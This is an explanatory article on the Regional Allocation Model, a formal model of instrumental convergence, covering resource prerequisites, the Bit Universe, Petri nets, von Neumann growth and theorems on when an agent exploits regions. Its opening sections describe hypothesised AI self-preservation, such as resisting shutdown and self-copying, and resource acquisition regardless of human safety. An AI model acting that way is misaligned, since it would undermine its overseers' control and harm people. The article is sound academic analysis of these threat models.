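# Resource prerequisites and the expansion of artificial agents in formal models

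## What kind of model is this, and what does it describe?

A resource prerequisite is a resource that an agent must hold or use up before it can take some action, or before that action has any effect. A space agency without fuel, a rocket and the know-how to fly it can do nothing on Mars, however useful Mars might be. Some formal models of artificial agents include such requirements. The agent starts with a few resources, gathers others, and can act in more of its world as its stock grows. Researchers can use such a model to work out whether a requirement only delays the agent's expansion, makes expansion use more resources than it yields, or rules it out.

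*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early model of this type, in which one agent divides its resources among separate regions of a universe and acts in each. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, and Nate Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's November 2015 announcement, *New paper*, Benson-Tilsen wrote the paper with contributions from Soares. They credit the core idea to Benya Fallenstein, another MIRI researcher. The philosopher David Thorstad later introduced the name "Regional Allocation Model" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which disputes how much such models reveal about the danger from AI.

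### The claim behind the model

Philosophers distinguish final goals from instrumental goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes final goals as the ends an agent values for their own sakes. An agent pursues instrumental goals because they help with something else. For most people, money is an instrumental goal and health is at least partly a final one.

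The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. His example was a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist shutdown, try to copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these behaviours in. A robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so a robot that chooses actions for their effect on its chess will choose actions that keep it running. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the same argument, lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, which help with almost any goal.

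Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental values because these would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. His candidates include self-preservation, better technology and more resources. He adds that the value of expansion depends on the agent's technology. Once an agent can build self-replicating probes, collecting distant matter takes so few resources that even a marginal gain justifies it. An agent without such technology may often find that further expansion is not worth the resources it takes.

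These arguments were all made in prose, and readers disagreed about them. Some thought they were obvious. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall expected powerful systems to behave well because cooperation and trade are themselves useful for most goals, and the physicist Frank Tipler expected resources to be so abundant that such systems would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted a setting precise enough to show under which assumptions an agent would trade, take resources or leave a region untouched. They acknowledged that the mathematics is easy and that their theorems will look trivial to anyone who already accepts Omohundro's argument. The value of the exercise, if it has any, is that it makes the assumptions explicit.

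### Regions, actions and resources

The universe of the model consists of n regions. Region i is always in some state sᵢ, drawn from a set Sᵢ of possible states. Time moves in discrete steps, and at each step the agent picks one action aᵢ for every region from that region's set of possible actions Aᵢ. A transition function then fixes what happens next:

Tᵢ : Aᵢ × Sᵢ → Sᵢ

The action in region i and the region's present state alone determine its next state. There is no element of chance, and the agent's action in one region has no direct effect on another. All the sets are finite.

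A resource is anything the agent can possess that changes which actions it can take. Energy, matter, machines and know-how all qualify, so the definitions can also cover technologies and the requirements of space travel. At time t the agent holds a resource pool Rᵗ, a subset of all the resources that could exist. It allocates a share Rᵢᵗ to each region i and can keep part of the pool back. The shares cannot overlap, so one resource cannot serve two regions in the same step. Aᵢ(Rᵢᵗ) is the set of actions available in region i with the share Rᵢᵗ. One action, HALT, is available in every region even with no resources. A region could still grow or decay when the agent does nothing there, because the definitions don't require HALT to leave it unchanged.

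Each region also has a resource transition function, Tᴿᵢ, which gives the resources that come back from the region after the step. It can return less than the agent put in, the same, or more. The new pool is

Rᵗ⁺¹ = (Rᵗ − ⋃ᵢ Rᵢᵗ) ∪ ⋃ᵢ Tᴿᵢ(Rᵢᵗ, aᵢᵗ, sᵢᵗ)

or, in words, whatever the agent kept back, together with whatever each region returned.

Under this formula, resources the agent keeps back carry over in full, and storing them uses up nothing. Since the agent can always leave a resource idle, having more never narrows its choices, which is why Benson-Tilsen and Soares can treat resources as never harmful to have. The formula also leaves out distance. A resource that comes out of one region at step 5 is available in every other region at step 6, unless the modeller writes a delay or a toll into the rules for particular regions. Because the pool is a set, a second copy of the same item adds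 nothing, so ten units of fuel have to enter as ten separately labelled items.

A strategy consists of all the agent's actions from step 0 to step k, with HALT compulsory in every region at the last step, plus the split of the pool at each step. A feasible strategy satisfies four conditions throughout:

- sᵗ⁺¹ = T(aᵗ, sᵗ): every region changes as its transition function dictates.
- Rᵗ⁺¹ = Tᴿ(Rᵗ, aᵗ, sᵗ): the pool changes by the update rule just given.
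- aᵢᵗ ∈ Aᵢ(Rᵢᵗ): in each region the agent takes only actions that the region's share permits.
- The shares do not overlap, and together they lie within Rᵗ: the agent cannot hand out what it does not hold.

(The published list prints the whole pool, Rᵗ, in the third condition, but the definitions around it make a region's actions depend on its own share.)

What remains is the agent's goal. Its utility function gives a number to the state of each region and adds the numbers up:

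U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The value of a whole history is the utility of its last state, U(sᵏ), and the agent follows a feasible strategy that maximizes this value. Several strategies may tie, in which case Benson-Tilsen and Soares study all of them. The utility sum doesn't include the resource pool, so an agent gains no utility from ending with a large stock of fuel. Resources in the model therefore have only instrumental value, by construction.

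### A universe with two regions

In a very small example, Region 1 is a mine, either full or empty, and Region 2 is a lamp, either dark or lit. The only resource is one piece of coal, which starts in the mine, so the agent's pool is initially empty.

In the mine, the agent can DIG without any resources, emptying a full mine and returning the coal. If it allocates coal to the mine, it can FILL, which uses up the coal and refills an empty mine. In the lamp's region, it can LIGHT the lamp, which requires coal and uses it up. HALT changes nothing in either region. A full mine is worth 2 and a lit lamp is worth 3, while an empty mine and a dark lamp are worth 0. The agent has two steps, numbered 0 and 1, before the compulsory HALT.

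| Step | Pool at the start | Coal goes to | Action in the mine | Action at the lamp | State afterwards | Utility of that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | nowhere | DIG | HALT | mine empty, lamp dark | 0 |
| 1 | coal | the lamp | HALT | LIGHT | mine empty, lamp lit | 3 |

The starting state has a utility of 2, so the agent gives up everything it has at step 0 to end with 3. No other feasible strategy does as well. Doing nothing yields 2, as does digging and then refilling the mine. Digging without using the coal yields 0. Lighting the lamp at step 0 is not feasible because the pool is empty. Refilling the mine and lighting the lamp together would yield 5, but one piece of coal cannot go to two regions.

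Coal is a prerequisite for lighting the lamp, and getting it takes a step. If only one step remained, the agent could empty the mine but never use the coal, and it would do best to leave the mine alone.

The rule that only the last state counts also affects the result. In Thorstad's restatement of the model, the agent adds up its utility over all time steps. Digging and lighting then scores 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, while doing nothing scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so the mine stays full. In the original version, a bad period doesn't lower the agent's score, however long it lasts, provided that the agent finishes in time. The original version therefore somewhat favors slow projects, such as a long campaign of gathering resources before a distant expansion.

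### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy of their own, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m places, and each place contains a 0, a 1 or an X. The digits stand for ordered matter and the X for matter in disorder. The agent has two kinds of action besides leaving things alone:

- It can burn up to one bit per region per step. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and turns that place into an X for good.
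- It can change up to one bit per region per step, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, if it has allocated at least one unit of energy to the region. The change uses up one unit.

Each 1 in region i adds wᵢ to the agent's utility, where the weight wᵢ is zero or positive. The agent therefore maximises a weighted count of 1s, and it must ruin a bit somewhere to make each new 1.

Suppose three regions each have one relevant bit. Region a has weight 1 and holds a 1, region b has weight 3 and holds a 0, and region c has weight 2 and holds a 0, so the starting utility is 1. If the agent burns the 1 in region a and uses the energy to set the bit in b, the utility is 3. If it instead burns the 0 in region c, which contributes nothing to utility, and uses that energy to set the bit in b, the utility is 4. The agent therefore does better to burn the bit in c than the one in a, even though c has more weight,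 so the weights alone do not determine which region it will consume.

The example works only if a 0 can serve as fuel. In Thorstad's retelling, only a 1 yields energy when burned, and under that rule the agent could reach no more than 3.

The agent is indifferent to a region of weight zero, meaning that its utility does not depend on the region's state, so the region's bits are useful only as fuel. If at least m bits elsewhere begin as 0s, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the indifferent region, or all but one. Part of the proof takes a strategy that leaves two of these bits unburned and adds a burn and a change at the end, so the result assumes that the agent has steps left.

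The Bit Universe is a limited model of expansion. Burning requires no resources, so the agent can start consuming every region at the first step. The agent also can't multiply its energy, because a region of m bits yields at most m units and no machine turns one unit into two. The general model allows both locked regions and productive machinery, which the Bit Universe lacks.

### What Benson-Tilsen and Soares left out

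The agent is a perfect planner that finds the best feasible strategy however many candidates there are. Ten regions with three actions each over twenty steps already give 3²⁰⁰ sequences of actions, roughly 10⁹⁵, without counting the ways of splitting the pool. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that perfect maximisation amounts to something close to omniscience, including knowledge of the laws of physics, and that practical algorithms have to approximate. They still infer that if a perfect maximiser would find some way to strip a region of its resources, a powerful system that approximates one would very likely do the same, provided it could work out how. That condition is demanding, and they accept that their model is unsuited to predicting when a particular limited agent would begin to behave like this.

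The agent also stands outside its environment. It occupies no region, runs on no hardware, and cannot be harmed, so self-preservation and self-improvement, two of the main items on Omohundro's list, are hard to express in the model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest workarounds. To represent death, certain states of certain regions could leave the agent with only ineffective actions from then on. To represent computing power, the agent could normally get an effective action only once every hundred turns, and more often after it acquires particular resources. They describe these devices as somewhat ad hoc and would prefer an agent that is part of the universe it acts on.

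The model divides the world into regions that affect one another only through the agent's resource pool. Real physics has no such built-in boundaries, and smoke from one place drifts to another. The authors chose this division so that they could state cleanly what it means for an agent to have an instrumental interest in a region but no final interest in it. Additive utility is part of the same choice, and it excludes some ordinary preferences, such as wanting two regions to match. Tarsney counts the regions, and the particular rules by which allocations generate new resources, among the substantial assumptions that limit how far results of this kind support a claim about agents in general.

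Finally, the model has only one agent. Any others are represented only through how a region responds. For instance, a defended region might return fewer resources than an undefended one, and the agent is supposed to foresee this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they don't properly treat competition over resources between similarly powerful agents. Their definitions rule out most such competition, because each region's next state depends only on its current state and on what the agent does there. Inhabitants of one region could build up stocks and defences at home, but they could never send anything to another region.

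## How does a model represent a technology that converts resources?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain how their general model can include productive machinery, which the Bit Universe lacks. The modeller represents a technology as a resource and adds an action that replaces some resources with others. Only an agent that holds the technology resource can take that action.

### A smelter

Suppose region 1 is a foundry, and a smelter there turns one unit of ore and one unit of energy into one unit of metal. The modeller adds an action, SMELT, and writes two rules for it. One rule states when the action is available:

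SMELT ∈ A₁(R) exactly when R contains the smelter, the ore and the energy

The other states what comes back from the region afterwards:

Tᴿ₁(R, SMELT, s₁) = (R − {ore, energy}) ∪ {metal}

If the agent allocates {smelter, ore, energy} to the foundry and smelts, it gets back {smelter, metal}. The ore and the energy are consumed inputs. The smelter is a returned input, because the agent can't smelt without it but still has it afterwards. An agent that wants five units of metal needs five units of ore, five of energy and one smelter, which it uses on five successive steps. Four more smelters would not make this foundry faster unless the modeller added an action that runs several at once, because the agent takes only one action per region per step.

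The modeller must also specify which resources come back when the agent takes a different action. The natural rule for HALT is that the whole share comes back. The definitions don't require this, though, and under a different rule a smelter left in an idle region could vanish.

Wear and delay are slightly harder to represent. If a smelter survives only two firings, the region can return metal and a "worn smelter", which is a different resource, after the first firing, and only metal after the second. If smelting takes three steps, the region's state can record that the furnace is loaded, and the region can return the smelter and the metal only when the load is ready.

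### Ten units of ore are ten different things

The pool is a set, so it can't hold two copies of the same item, and an agent that smelts two loads under the rules above ends up with only one piece of metal. To keep both pieces, the modeller has to number the units (ore₁, ore₂, energy₁, energy₂ and so on) and give SMELT a rule for which units it uses. SMELT could take the lowest-numbered ore and energy in the share and return the metal with the same number as the ore.

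A solar panel is harder to model because it uses no ore from which its output could take a number. A region's output depends only on the share, the action and the region's state. If the panel returns energy₁ at every step, an agent that still holds energy₁ gains nothing. The modeller can let the region's state count upwards, or define separate actions COLLECT₁, COLLECT₂ and so on, so that the agent can choose a unit of energy it doesn't already hold.

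All the sets in the model are finite, so the number of labelled units limits how much of a resource the agent can hold. With a thousand energy labels, the agent can never hold more than a thousand units of energy at once, whatever its machines can do. A modeller who wants to study growth has to include enough labels that this limit doesn't determine the result.

### Machines and recipes

The shares that the agent gives to different regions cannot overlap, so an agent with one smelter can run it in only one region per step. This rule makes every resource what economists call a rival good, meaning that one person's use of it interferes with another's. That is correct for a smelter but wrong for techniques, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention alongside machines, since a hundred foundries can use the knowledge of how to smelt at the same time.

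The obvious fix is to add a COPY action, available in any region whose share contains a recipe and a unit of energy, which uses the energy and returns the original recipe plus a second one. The agent can send the two recipes to separate regions and copy each again, so after three steps and seven units of energy, eight foundries can use the recipe at once. The same rule covers machines if copying them requires more. A second smelter, for example, might take metal, a lot of energy and several steps. At the other extreme, a single action that uses no resources could return as many recipes as there are regions, and the agent would then have the technique everywhere one step after learning it.

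A modeller could also drop the recipe from the list of resources and let the agent smelt wherever it has a smelter, ore and energy. This simplifies the model when every version of the agent knows how to smelt, but know-how can then no longer be a prerequisite.

### The region's share or the whole pool?

How rival a technology is also depends on which of two published definitions of feasibility is used. In the text, an action's feasibility depends on the region's own share of resources, but in the formal list of feasibility conditions it depends on the whole pool. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't discuss this difference, so the consequences below are inferences from the definitions, not their results.

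In the mine and lamp example, the agent holds one piece of coal after digging. If a region's share of the resources determines what the agent can do there, the agent must choose between refilling the mine and lighting the lamp, and its maximum utility is 3. If the whole pool determines this, the coal makes both actions available at once. A region's next state depends only on its present state and the action, so the mine ends up full and the lamp lit, for a utility of 5. The agent can even hold the coal back from both regions while it does this and still have it afterwards.

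The smelter example fails in a similar way. If prerequisites are tested against the agent's whole pool of resources, an agent that owns a smelter, ore and energy is allowed to smelt in a foundry to which it has allocated nothing. The rule for returned resources then gives it a piece of metal, and it also keeps all its ore and energy. A modeller can prevent this by writing the rule so that it returns metal only if the share allocated to the foundry contained the ingredients. The lamp example can't be repaired this way, because the function that determines a region's next state doesn't take resources as an input.

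The whole-pool version also undermines the theorems' assumption that extra resources never hurt. When the available actions depend on the share of resources allocated, an agent with a larger pool can always allocate exactly what it would have allocated from a smaller one. But if the actions depend on the whole pool, a modeller could write rules under which acquiring a resource removes an action, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares would need a further assumption to exclude such rules.

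They almost certainly meant the region's share. In the Bit Universe, the agent can change a bit only in a region to which it has allocated energy. *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a blog post by a doctoral student in computer science, also interprets the allocation as determining which actions the agent can choose. Thorstad simplifies further by giving each region a fixed list of acts and making only the new resources depend on the region's share. The smelter fits that version because the agent can always try to smelt but gets metal only if the ingredients are there. A requirement such as coal for the lamp doesn't fit, because in his restatement an act's effect on a region's state doesn't depend on resources.

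The whole-pool test is still reasonable for knowledge. A modeller could use a mixed rule that tests recipes against everything the agent holds, and machines, ore and energy against only the region's share. The agent could then use the same recipe in every region at once, but not the same smelter.

### Petri nets count the units

Numbering every piece of ore is tedious, and older formalisms count the pieces instead. One of these is the Petri net, which goes back to the 1962 dissertation of the German computer scientist Carl Adam Petri. Murata's tutorial survey *Petri Nets* (1989) describes these nets as diagrams with two kinds of node. Places, drawn as circles, hold tokens. Transitions, drawn as bars or boxes, stand for events. Arrows connect places to transitions and transitions to places, and each arrow has a whole-number weight.

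Murata says the theory has only one rule to learn. A transition is enabled when each of its input places holds at least as many tokens as the weight of the arrow from that place. When it fires, it removes that many tokens from each input place and adds to each output place as many tokens as the weight of the arrow to that place. His example is the reaction 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O. With two tokens of hydrogen and two of oxygen, the transition can fire once, which leaves one token of oxygen and two of water. It can't fire again because there is no hydrogen left.

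In a Petri net, the smelter looks like this:

| | Ore | Energy | Smelter | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tokens added | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Net change | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Murata calls a double connection like the smelter's, with one arrow in and one arrow out, a self-loop. Many calculations with Petri nets use only the net changes, which are in the bottom row of the table. Cabasino, Giua and Seatzu point out that the zero for a self-loop hides the connection altogether. Relying on net changes alone would be a bad mistake in a study of prerequisites, because an agent with ore and energy but no smelter could then make metal.

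The same problem arises in vector addition systems, which Richard Karp and Raymond Miller introduced in 1969 and which are equivalent to Petri nets for most purposes. A vector addition system is a list of counters, and each move adds a fixed list of whole numbers to them, provided that no counter falls below zero. With the counters in the order of the table, the single move (−1, −1, 0, +1) can happen without a smelter. The modeller has to split it into (−1, −1, −1, 0) followed by (0, 0, +1, +1), with a marker that ties the two moves together. Murata removes self-loops from nets in much the same way, by adding one place and one transition. Here, a token in the added place represents a smelter in use.

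Limits on storage can also become prerequisites. Murata gives a place a capacity by pairing it with a complementary place whose tokens represent the unused capacity. An empty warehouse with space for ten units of metal gets a "free space" place with ten tokens. Smelting removes one token, and any process that uses metal puts one back. In the Regional Allocation Model, the labels that the agent doesn't hold serve the same purpose.

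Theorists of Petri nets have also asked whether tokens should have identities. Kock (2020), in *Whole-grain Petri nets and processes*, distinguishes treating tokens as individual elements of a set from treating them as only a number. The Regional Allocation Model represents resources as individual units. For resources the number is usually enough, since tokens that represent resources have identical capabilities (*Reversible Computation in Petri Nets*, 2021). The distinction also makes no difference in safe nets, where no place ever holds more than one token (*Configuration Structures, Event Structures and Petri Nets*, 2009). A modeller who gives every numbered unit its own place gets a safe net, provided that no action returns a unit the agent already has.

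Numbering interchangeable units doesn't change what the agent can achieve, but it makes the model much bigger. Ten numbered units of ore and ten of energy allow 2²⁰ different pools, or about a million, whereas a model that records only the amounts has 121.

### Von Neumann's growth model

A Petri net shows which conversions are possible. A modeller can use economics to find how fast a set of conversions can make an agent's stocks grow. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), the English translation of a 1937 German paper, describes an economy with m processes and n goods, in which goods are made mainly from each other. One run of process i uses aᵢⱼ units of good j and produces bᵢⱼ units of it one time step later. The aᵢⱼ form the input matrix and the bᵢⱼ form the output matrix.

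A machine that survives a run appears in both the input and output matrices, so the model records that the input was returned. Von Neumann treats each stage of wear as a different good with its own process. He also breaks slow processes into single steps with intermediate products, and the smelter example needed both of these methods.

Process i runs at an intensity xᵢ, which can be any number from zero upwards, including a fraction. The expansion factor α is the largest number for which some choice of intensities, not all zero, satisfies

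α · Σᵢ aᵢⱼ xᵢ ≤ Σᵢ bᵢⱼ xᵢ for every good j

The economy produces at least α times as much of every good as it used, so it can run all the same processes at α times the scale in the next step, and so on indefinitely. Von Neumann notes that α can be below 1, in which case the processes are unproductive and the economy can only shrink.

Consider an economy with two goods, machines and energy, and two processes:

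| | Machines used | Energy used | Machines produced | Energy produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Process 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One run of each | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In process 1, a machine gathers energy, and in process 2, a machine builds another machine. Running each process once turns two machines and two units of energy into three of each, so both stocks grow by a factor of 1.5. An agent that starts with 8 machines and 8 units of energy, and always splits them equally between the processes, has 12 of each after one step, 18 after two and 27 after three. It can't split 27 machines equally, though von Neumann's equations would allow it to run each process 13.5 times.

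Neither process is much use alone. An agent that runs only process 1 accumulates energy but never has more than eight machines. If it runs only process 2, it has 16 machines after one step but no energy to run them.

If the agent starts with equal stocks and puts a fraction p of its machines into process 1, machines grow by a factor of 2 − p and energy by a factor of 3p. With p = 0.4 these factors are 1.6 and 1.2, so energy limits the economy's growth. With p = 0.6 they are 1.4 and 1.8, so machines limit it. The smaller factor is largest when the two are equal, at p = 0.5.

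### Why no mixture grows faster

Trying out mixtures is impractical with two hundred processes, but von Neumann's prices offer a shorter check. Let a machine be worth 3 and a unit of energy be worth 1. A run of either process uses one machine and one unit of energy, worth 4 in total. Process 1 produces one machine and three units of energy, worth 6. Process 2 produces two machines, also worth 6. Any mixture therefore multiplies the value of its inputs by exactly 1.5. If every stock grew by a larger factor, the total value would too, so no mixture can make every stock grow by a factor of more than 1.5.

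The same argument works in symbols. Suppose x₁ runs of process 1 and x₂ runs of process 2 make both stocks grow by a factor g. Then:

- for machines, g(x₁ + x₂) ≤ x₁ + 2x₂
- for energy, g(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 3x₁

Multiplying the machine line by 3 and adding the energy line gives 4g(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 6(x₁ + x₂), so g is at most 1.5. The Regional Allocation Model allows free storage, but this doesn't raise the limit, because stored goods keep their value without gaining any.

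Von Neumann proved that a suitable set of prices always exists. The greatest possible expansion factor equals the lowest interest factor at which no process makes a profit. In the example, an agent that had to pay 50 percent interest per step on its inputs would break even on both processes. His proof assumes that every process uses or produces at least a little of every good. Without such a condition, the economy might split into unconnected sectors that grow at different rates. Real technologies rarely satisfy this assumption, since a smelter neither uses nor makes wheat, although von Neumann points out that the amounts can be arbitrarily small.

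John Kemeny, Oskar Morgenstern and Gerald Thompson generalized the model in 1956, and QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, an online lecture with code, computes growth rates and prices with the help of a two-player game. One player picks a process and the other picks a good. The first player wins the amount of that good the process produces, minus α times the amount it uses. At α = 1.5, the payoffs in the example are:

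| | Machines | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Process 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

If the first player picks each process half the time, the average payoff is zero whichever good the second player picks. If the second player picks machines three times as often as energy, the average payoff is zero whichever process the first player picks. The first player's proportions are the intensities, and the second player's are the prices.

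A single agent has nobody to trade with, so the prices are exchange rates within its plan. For the purpose of growth, one machine is worth three units of energy. The agent can also use the prices to tell whether a new technology would help. If it could improve process 1 to yield four units of energy instead of three, the output would be worth 7, more than the current 6. The agent should then run the improved process twice for every three runs of process 2, which turns five of each good into eight and raises the expansion factor to 1.6. If a variant yields only two units of energy, its output is worth 5, less than the current 6, so the agent can ignore it.

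The agent in the Regional Allocation Model wouldn't always choose balanced growth, because growth is not its goal. If it needed as many machines as possible for a project at the next step, it would put everything into process 2, even though its energy would then run out.

### What the formalisms leave out

| | Regional Allocation Model | Petri net | Von Neumann's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts | numbered items in a finite set | whole numbers of tokens | any amounts, including fractions |
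| Returned inputs | come back with the region's other resources | arrows in both directions | entries in both matrices |
| Time | one action per region per step | none in the basic version | one step per process |
| How actions are chosen | to maximize utility | not specified | for balanced growth, at prices that leave no profit |

A Petri net has no goal, and in Murata's words an enabled transition "may or may not fire". The basic version also has no clock, so one smelter can process any amount of ore without time passing, although timed versions exist. Murata calls complexity a major weakness of Petri nets, because a net for even a modest system tends to become too large to analyse. (Deciding whether an agent can ever reach a given stock is a hard problem of its own.)

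Von Neumann's model has no regions. It assumes that a process works equally well at any scale and that natural factors of production, including labour, can expand without limit. Suppose instead that each new machine in the two-process economy also takes one unit of ore, and there are only 1,000 units. An agent that starts with 8 machines and multiplies them by 1.5 each step runs out of ore during the twelfth step. With 2,000 units, it runs out during the fourteenth.

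All three formalisms also require the modeller to list every technology in advance. Von Neumann takes the input and output quantities as given, a Petri net has a fixed set of transitions, and the Regional Allocation Model has a fixed set of resources and actions. A modeller can write research as an action, for instance one that turns a laboratory and some energy into a blueprint and returns the laboratory. But the blueprint, the resources needed to produce it and everything it makes possible are then in the model from the start, and a perfect planner knows about them at step 0. An agent can still invest in technology, as an AI does in a model by the economist Joshua Gans, but it can't discover anything the modeller didn't think of.

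An agent can always leave a technology unused, so adding one to the list never lowers the expansion factor in von Neumann's model or the best utility available in the Regional Allocation Model. An incomplete list can therefore understate what the agent can do, whereas assuming unlimited ore can overstate it. If a model implies that the agent can never obtain some resource, that result holds only for the technologies on the list.

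## How does a model close off distant regions, and when will an agent pay to open them?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares devote one sentence to space travel, describing regions where the agent's actions have no effect until it "obtains and spends" the resources needed to travel there. Such a region is closed, and the quantity of resources the agent spends to open it is the opening cost. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't write out the rules for a closed region or put one in the Bit Universe, but their definitions are enough to build one.

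### A lock, a toll or a pass

Let the state of distant region j have two parts. One part records whether the region is shut or open, and the other, x, records everything else about it. Let Q be the prerequisite, for instance c units of energy. The modeller then writes these rules:

- OPEN ∈ Aⱼ(R) exactly when the share R contains Q.
- OPEN turns (shut, x) into (open, x), and the region returns R − Q.
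- Every other action leaves (shut, x) as it was, and the region returns R.
- In an open region, actions have their ordinary effects.

The actions available in a region depend only on the agent's share of resources there, so the region's state has to record whether the region is locked. An agent can try to burn a bit in a locked region, but the bit doesn't change and the agent gets no energy. If the region changes by itself, as an ageing star does, then an action with "no effect" has to have the same effect as HALT.

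The modeller could make each effective action in the region use up some fuel, instead of requiring a fixed amount once to open it. In the Bit Universe, burning a bit yields one unit of energy, so an agent that uses five units to open a lock recovers them after burning five bits. If each burned bit uses up one unit instead, the region never yields any surplus energy.

A region could also require a pass, such as a reusable ship, which the agent gets back with the rest of the share. The agent then uses nothing up, but one ship can serve only one region per step. Real journeys combine these requirements, since a crew uses up its fuel but keeps its know-how.

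### Distance without geography

The agent's resource pool has no location, so a distant region differs from a near one only in the resources the agent needs before it can act there. This requirement has to represent the fuel, equipment and everything else that makes a long journey difficult. Once the agent has spent the resources to open the region, its distance no longer matters.

A modeller can represent distance by giving every resource a location. "Energy at home" and "energy in region j" become different resources, and each region responds only to resources that are already there. To move energy, the agent needs a SHIP action, which replaces a unit in one place with a unit in another and may use up fuel or lose part of the cargo. If shipping takes time, the modeller can add the route as a separate region whose state records what is in transit and when it will arrive.

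These changes affect some expeditions much more than others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say an agent might open a region to arrange it according to the agent's values or to use the region's resources for something else. Shipping losses reduce what an agent gains if it wants fuel for its home region, but an agent that only wants to rearrange the new region doesn't need to ship anything back.

### Three theorems about regions the agent doesn't care about

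Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about when an agent takes resources from a region to which it is indifferent or nearly indifferent. The theorems depend on which resources each action returns. A null action returns no resources beyond the region's share. An action preserves resources if it returns at least the whole share.

A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action isn't null. For example, the agent might allocate a shovel to a quarry, dig, and get back the shovel and a stone. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources. Digging would be a free lunch if the agent could do it without a shovel, and burning a bit in the Bit Universe is one. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plan for the other regions if it needs only resources that this plan leaves idle.

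**Theorem 1.** If the agent is indifferent to the quarry and digging there is compatible with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in the quarry.

The proof starts with an optimal strategy. If it already includes a non-null action in the quarry, the claim holds. Otherwise, we can replace its quarry actions with digging. The shovel was idle and comes back after every step, so the agent always has at least the resources it had under the old strategy and can act as before in every other region. Those regions end in the same states, and the agent doesn't care about the quarry, so the new strategy has the same utility and is also optimal.

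This conclusion is weak because the agent may be choosing between tied strategies. An agent that has no use for stones and breaks ties by leaving things alone won't dig. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude only that digging is hard to rule out. For a free lunch, the theorem holds whatever the agent wants elsewhere, because a plan that needs no resources is compatible with every strategy.

**Theorem 2.** Let u be the best utility the agent can get outside the quarry without any resources from it. Suppose a plan for the other regions achieves more than u but needs extra resources, and a compatible cheap lunch in the quarry supplies them at the right times. If the agent is indifferent to the quarry, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

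Suppose the agent can reach a utility of 10 elsewhere without stones and 16 with them. A strategy that takes only null actions in the quarry gets no new resources from it. The agent could carry out the rest of that strategy without the quarry, so the strategy scores at most 10. Digging up the stones and using them scores 16, so no strategy that leaves them in the ground is optimal.

**Theorem 3.** The same conclusion holds for an agent that cares about the quarry if the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference in utility between any two states of the quarry.

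If the quarry's best state is worth 5 more than its worst, the agent still digs for a gain of 6. The proof assumes the least favorable case, in which digging leaves the quarry in its worst state and not digging leaves it in its best. Even then, digging gives the agent a net gain of 1. If the difference were 7, Theorem 3 wouldn't determine whether the agent digs, because digging might do less than the worst possible damage.

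### A spent prerequisite is not a cheap lunch

None of the three theorems applies directly to a locked region. While the region is shut, every action except OPEN returns exactly the share, so it is null. OPEN returns the share minus the prerequisite, so it doesn't preserve resources. A cheap lunch must include a non-null action, and all its actions must preserve resources, so a locked region can't contain one, however rich it is. A region that requires only a reusable pass can contain one, because the agent gets the pass back.

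Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example of a cheap lunch has the same problem. They say the term is meant to cover actions that eventually return the resources they use, such as making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first. But their definition requires the agent to get back all its inputs at every step, and the energy used to make a panel only comes back later. Strictly speaking, building a panel isn't a cheap lunch, although collecting energy with a finished one is.

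The strict definition makes the proofs easy because if every action returns its inputs, the agent can never run short of something it needs elsewhere. But the proof of Theorem 1 would also work under the weaker condition that at every step the agent still has whatever its plan for the other regions will use. An agent meets this condition if it builds a panel with spare energy, or opens a distant region with energy it would never have used.

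A modeller can also bring locked regions under Theorem 2 by moving the expense. Suppose the agent spends the energy at home, on an action that returns a permit, and the distant region responds to any agent that has allocated the permit to it. Only the plan for the indifferent region has to preserve resources, so the spending at home no longer matters. The permit comes back after every step, and burning distant bits with it is a cheap lunch. Theorem 2 then applies if the agent does better by buying the permit and using the distant energy than it could do without the distant region. (Neither this repair nor the weaker condition is in the paper.)

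### The comparison that settles it

A simpler argument covers locks, tolls and passes. Let V₁ be the highest utility among all feasible strategies that acquire the prerequisite, and V₀ the highest among those that don't. If V₁ > V₀, every optimal strategy acquires the prerequisite, because a strategy that doesn't can score at most V₀. If V₁ < V₀, no optimal strategy acquires it. If V₁ = V₀, there are optimal strategies of both kinds.

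This needs no assumption about indifference or about what comes back at each step. But it is close to a tautology, and the hard part is finding V₀ and V₁. In particular, the calculation has to count as a loss whatever else the agent could have done with the resources spent on the prerequisite. Since the agent gets no utility from leftover fuel, it loses nothing by spending fuel that it couldn't use for anything else.

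### Twelve bits at home and twenty far away

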